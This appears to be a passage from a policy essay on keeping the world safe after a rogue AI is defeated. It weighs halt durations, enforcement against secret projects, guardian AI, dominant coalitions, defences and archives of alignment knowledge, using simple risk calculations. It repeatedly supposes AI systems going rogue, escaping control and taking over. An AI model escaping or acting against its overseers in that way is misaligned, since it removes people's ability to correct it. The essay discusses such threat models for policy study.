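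Even a proven alignment method would not be enough if some builders ignored it. Suppose 95% of new systems use a method that fails one time in 1,000, while careless builders make the other 5% without it and lose control of half of them. On average, 2.6% of all systems would go rogue, and careless builders would have made nearly all of those. "Solving alignment" therefore has to mean either finding a method cheap enough that almost everybody uses it or keeping some of the inspectors at work to stop those who don't.

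Waiting is also risky, because each extra year gives researchers more time but gives a secret project another chance to finish first. Suppose lifting the halt today would carry a 20% risk of disaster, and research cuts that risk by a tenth each year. Suppose also that a successor built in secret would have a 50% chance of going rogue, and that only the first successor counts, whoever builds it. The table gives the total risk for two rates of successful cheating.

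| Halt ends after | Secret successor has a 1% chance a year | Secret successor has a 0.1% chance a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 20% | 20% |
| 14 years | 10.5% | 5.2% |
| 35 years | 15.2% | 2.2% |
| 100 years | 31.7% | 4.8% |

If cheating has a 1% chance of succeeding each year, the best time to lift the halt is after about 14 years, and waiting a century is worse than not waiting. If inspectors cut this chance to 0.1%, waiting is useful for about 35 years. Good enforcement is therefore valuable mostly because it gives researchers more time. These figures depend on steady progress in alignment, which is not guaranteed. If the research stalls after ten years, waiting longer only adds risk, and governments would have to choose between a halt that was slowly failing and an AI they did not trust. Scher and colleagues expect that leaders might face this choice.

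Some AI companies hope to shorten the wait by having AI systems do the alignment research. The MIRI researchers reply that early systems may not be able to solve the problem and that more capable ones are more dangerous to build. They also doubt that developers could be sure the systems were trustworthy or safely contained. People who had recently fought an AI would probably find this reply convincing.

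A temporary ban could also become permanent. In his 2023 essay, Matthew Barnett observed that some moratoriums end quickly while others turn into indefinite bans, and he worried that a general call for a pause could lead to an indefinite ban. The MIRI draft gives some grounds for this worry. Permanent changes to its limits require the council's agreement, so either the United States or China could keep the ban in force alone. A country that was behind in alignment research, or simply content with the status quo, might do so. Officials would also have the same lopsided incentive to delay as regulators of other risky technologies.

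The draft requires a review conference every three years, and according to the proposal, leaders could end the halt early if they came to think a shorter one was enough. Either country could still veto that decision. But letting either country end the halt alone would give the more impatient government control over everybody's safety, which is surely worse in the years just after a war.

### Guardians and dominant coalitions

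A sufficiently capable AI that people could trust might watch for dangerous projects everywhere and stop them before they finished. Unlike voters, it would not lose interest, so the rebuild hazard might fall close to zero and stay there. People could then use AI freely for other purposes.

People would have to solve alignment before building a guardian AI, though. Otherwise they would be deliberately creating another AI strong enough to defeat every rival and giving it the authority to do so. Even after alignment seemed solved, a mistake in a guardian would do more harm than one in an ordinary system, because people would have removed whatever could have opposed it.

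A coalition of governments could do the same job with less capable AI, or with none. MacAskill sees a slight reason to concentrate power in this way. He argues that if several rival states have powerful AI, a war or an engineered disease is more likely to set civilisation back and force it to develop AI again. If one broadly trusted coalition controlled the leading AI and much of the world's military power, fewer governments could start a global war, and dangerous technologies would be easier to retire. But he warns that a malevolent or incompetent ruler could make a terrible future permanent.

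One commenter on his draft objected that trying to become the dominant power might start the war it was meant to prevent, because leaders with nuclear weapons might rather fight than accept even benign foreign rule. Another suggested that rulers treat their people better when they fear foreign rivals, so a world government might face more unrest than today's states do.

A country close to dominance could try to reassure its rivals, but Patell and Guest explain that the rivals might not believe it, because even a government that planned to abuse its power would have every reason to behave well until nobody could stop it. The usual penalties for breaking a promise, such as a damaged reputation, may also seem trivial compared with permanent control of the world. The best remedy would be to make abuse difficult or impossible in practice, but the most convincing ways to do this depend partly on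 technology that doesn't exist. Patell and Guest are more hopeful about cases where rivals aren't sure that dominance is possible, or expect it to be brief, since modest reassurance might then be enough to prevent an attack.

Barnett and Scher examine an American project to reach superintelligence first and use it to control AI development everywhere. They list seven things the project must do: keep its lead, keep the technology from terrorists, avoid war, overcome any hardware and software limits, avoid building a misaligned AI, turn its lead into decisive power, and prevent a seizure of power at home. If it had an independent 80% chance of succeeding at each, it would succeed at all seven only about 21% of the time. In practice the seven are connected, so this figure is only a rough guide. Barnett and Scher call the plan reckless and rate it as high-risk for loss of control, war and a lasting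 bad regime.

After a victory over a rogue AI, one country might become dominant without anybody planning it. If it kept its chip factories and the others lost theirs, it could prevent rebuilding elsewhere for some years by refusing to sell chips. Its power would last only as long as it stayed united and kept its advantage. If it had a 0.5% chance each year of losing control through civil war, decline or a rival's recovery, its chance of losing control within a century would be about 39%. The council of two in the MIRI draft is a milder version of this dominance. Each power would restrain the other, but a quarrel between them could end the protection.

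### Preparing for AI's return

Because all the other strategies may fail, people should also prepare for a dangerous successor. They could repair software flaws before an AI exploits them, build hospitals and power stations that can run without outside networks, and store vaccines and spare parts. These measures could lower the chance that losing control of an AI became a catastrophe, though they would do little to stop anyone from building one. They would also help against human attackers and natural disasters, so voters might keep paying for them after they stopped worrying about AI.

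Both MIRI papers are pessimistic about relying on defence. Some weapons, such as engineered diseases, seem easier to make than to defend against. Defenders might eventually win in other areas, for example by fixing the flaws in important software, but Scher and colleagues expect a period in which an AI can attack systems that nobody has yet repaired. What survivors learned from fighting the last AI might also be of little use against a much more capable one.

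MacAskill also suggests refuges, which are secure, well-supplied places where people could survive a disaster while keeping advanced skills and technology. A refuge would shorten the recovery. But if it preserved AI chips and models to help its residents rebuild industry quickly, it might also let them rebuild AI before they had good institutions to govern it. A refuge meant to guard against rogue AI might do better to preserve medicine, farming and basic engineering, but not AI chips.

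He also proposes recording the most important findings about alignment on acid-free paper, microfilm or etched metal and storing copies in several places. Good paper and microfilm can last for centuries, and a reader needs little more than a magnifying lens to read them. He thinks this could be very valuable for its cost.

Some commenters doubted that archives would make much difference. The one who thought the main ideas would fit into a small book found it hard to imagine a recovering civilisation failing for lack of them. Another argued that developers use closely related techniques to make AI capable and to align it, so a society that could build an advanced AI might also rediscover how to align it. That is plausible if alignment is fairly easy, but if it needs separate ideas that took decades to find, losing them could be disastrous.

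Leaving out some knowledge may matter as much as preserving the rest. A third commenter said the worst case is losing knowledge of alignment while keeping knowledge of how to build very effective AI. A general library of computer science could accidentally cause this. The commenter then wondered whether knowledge of how to build AI might be worth keeping after all, because researchers need capable systems to do useful alignment work.

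People who had beaten a misaligned AI would not yet have a working method to put in the archive. But they could record how developers had trained the AI, which warning signs they had missed, how it escaped and what finally stopped it. Engineers could use this record even if the next AI worked differently, and it would give later generations a reason to keep a ban.

Later generations might not heed a warning about AI. Hundreds of old stones along Japan's north-eastern coast carry tsunami warnings. One in the village of Aneyoshi, put up after a tsunami in 1933, has an inscription telling people not to build homes below it. The villagers obeyed, and in 2011 the water stopped about 100 metres short of the stone. Many other communities had built on low ground despite similar warnings. Aneyoshi's villagers had an unusually simple instruction to follow, and the stone's position showed them where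 the danger began.
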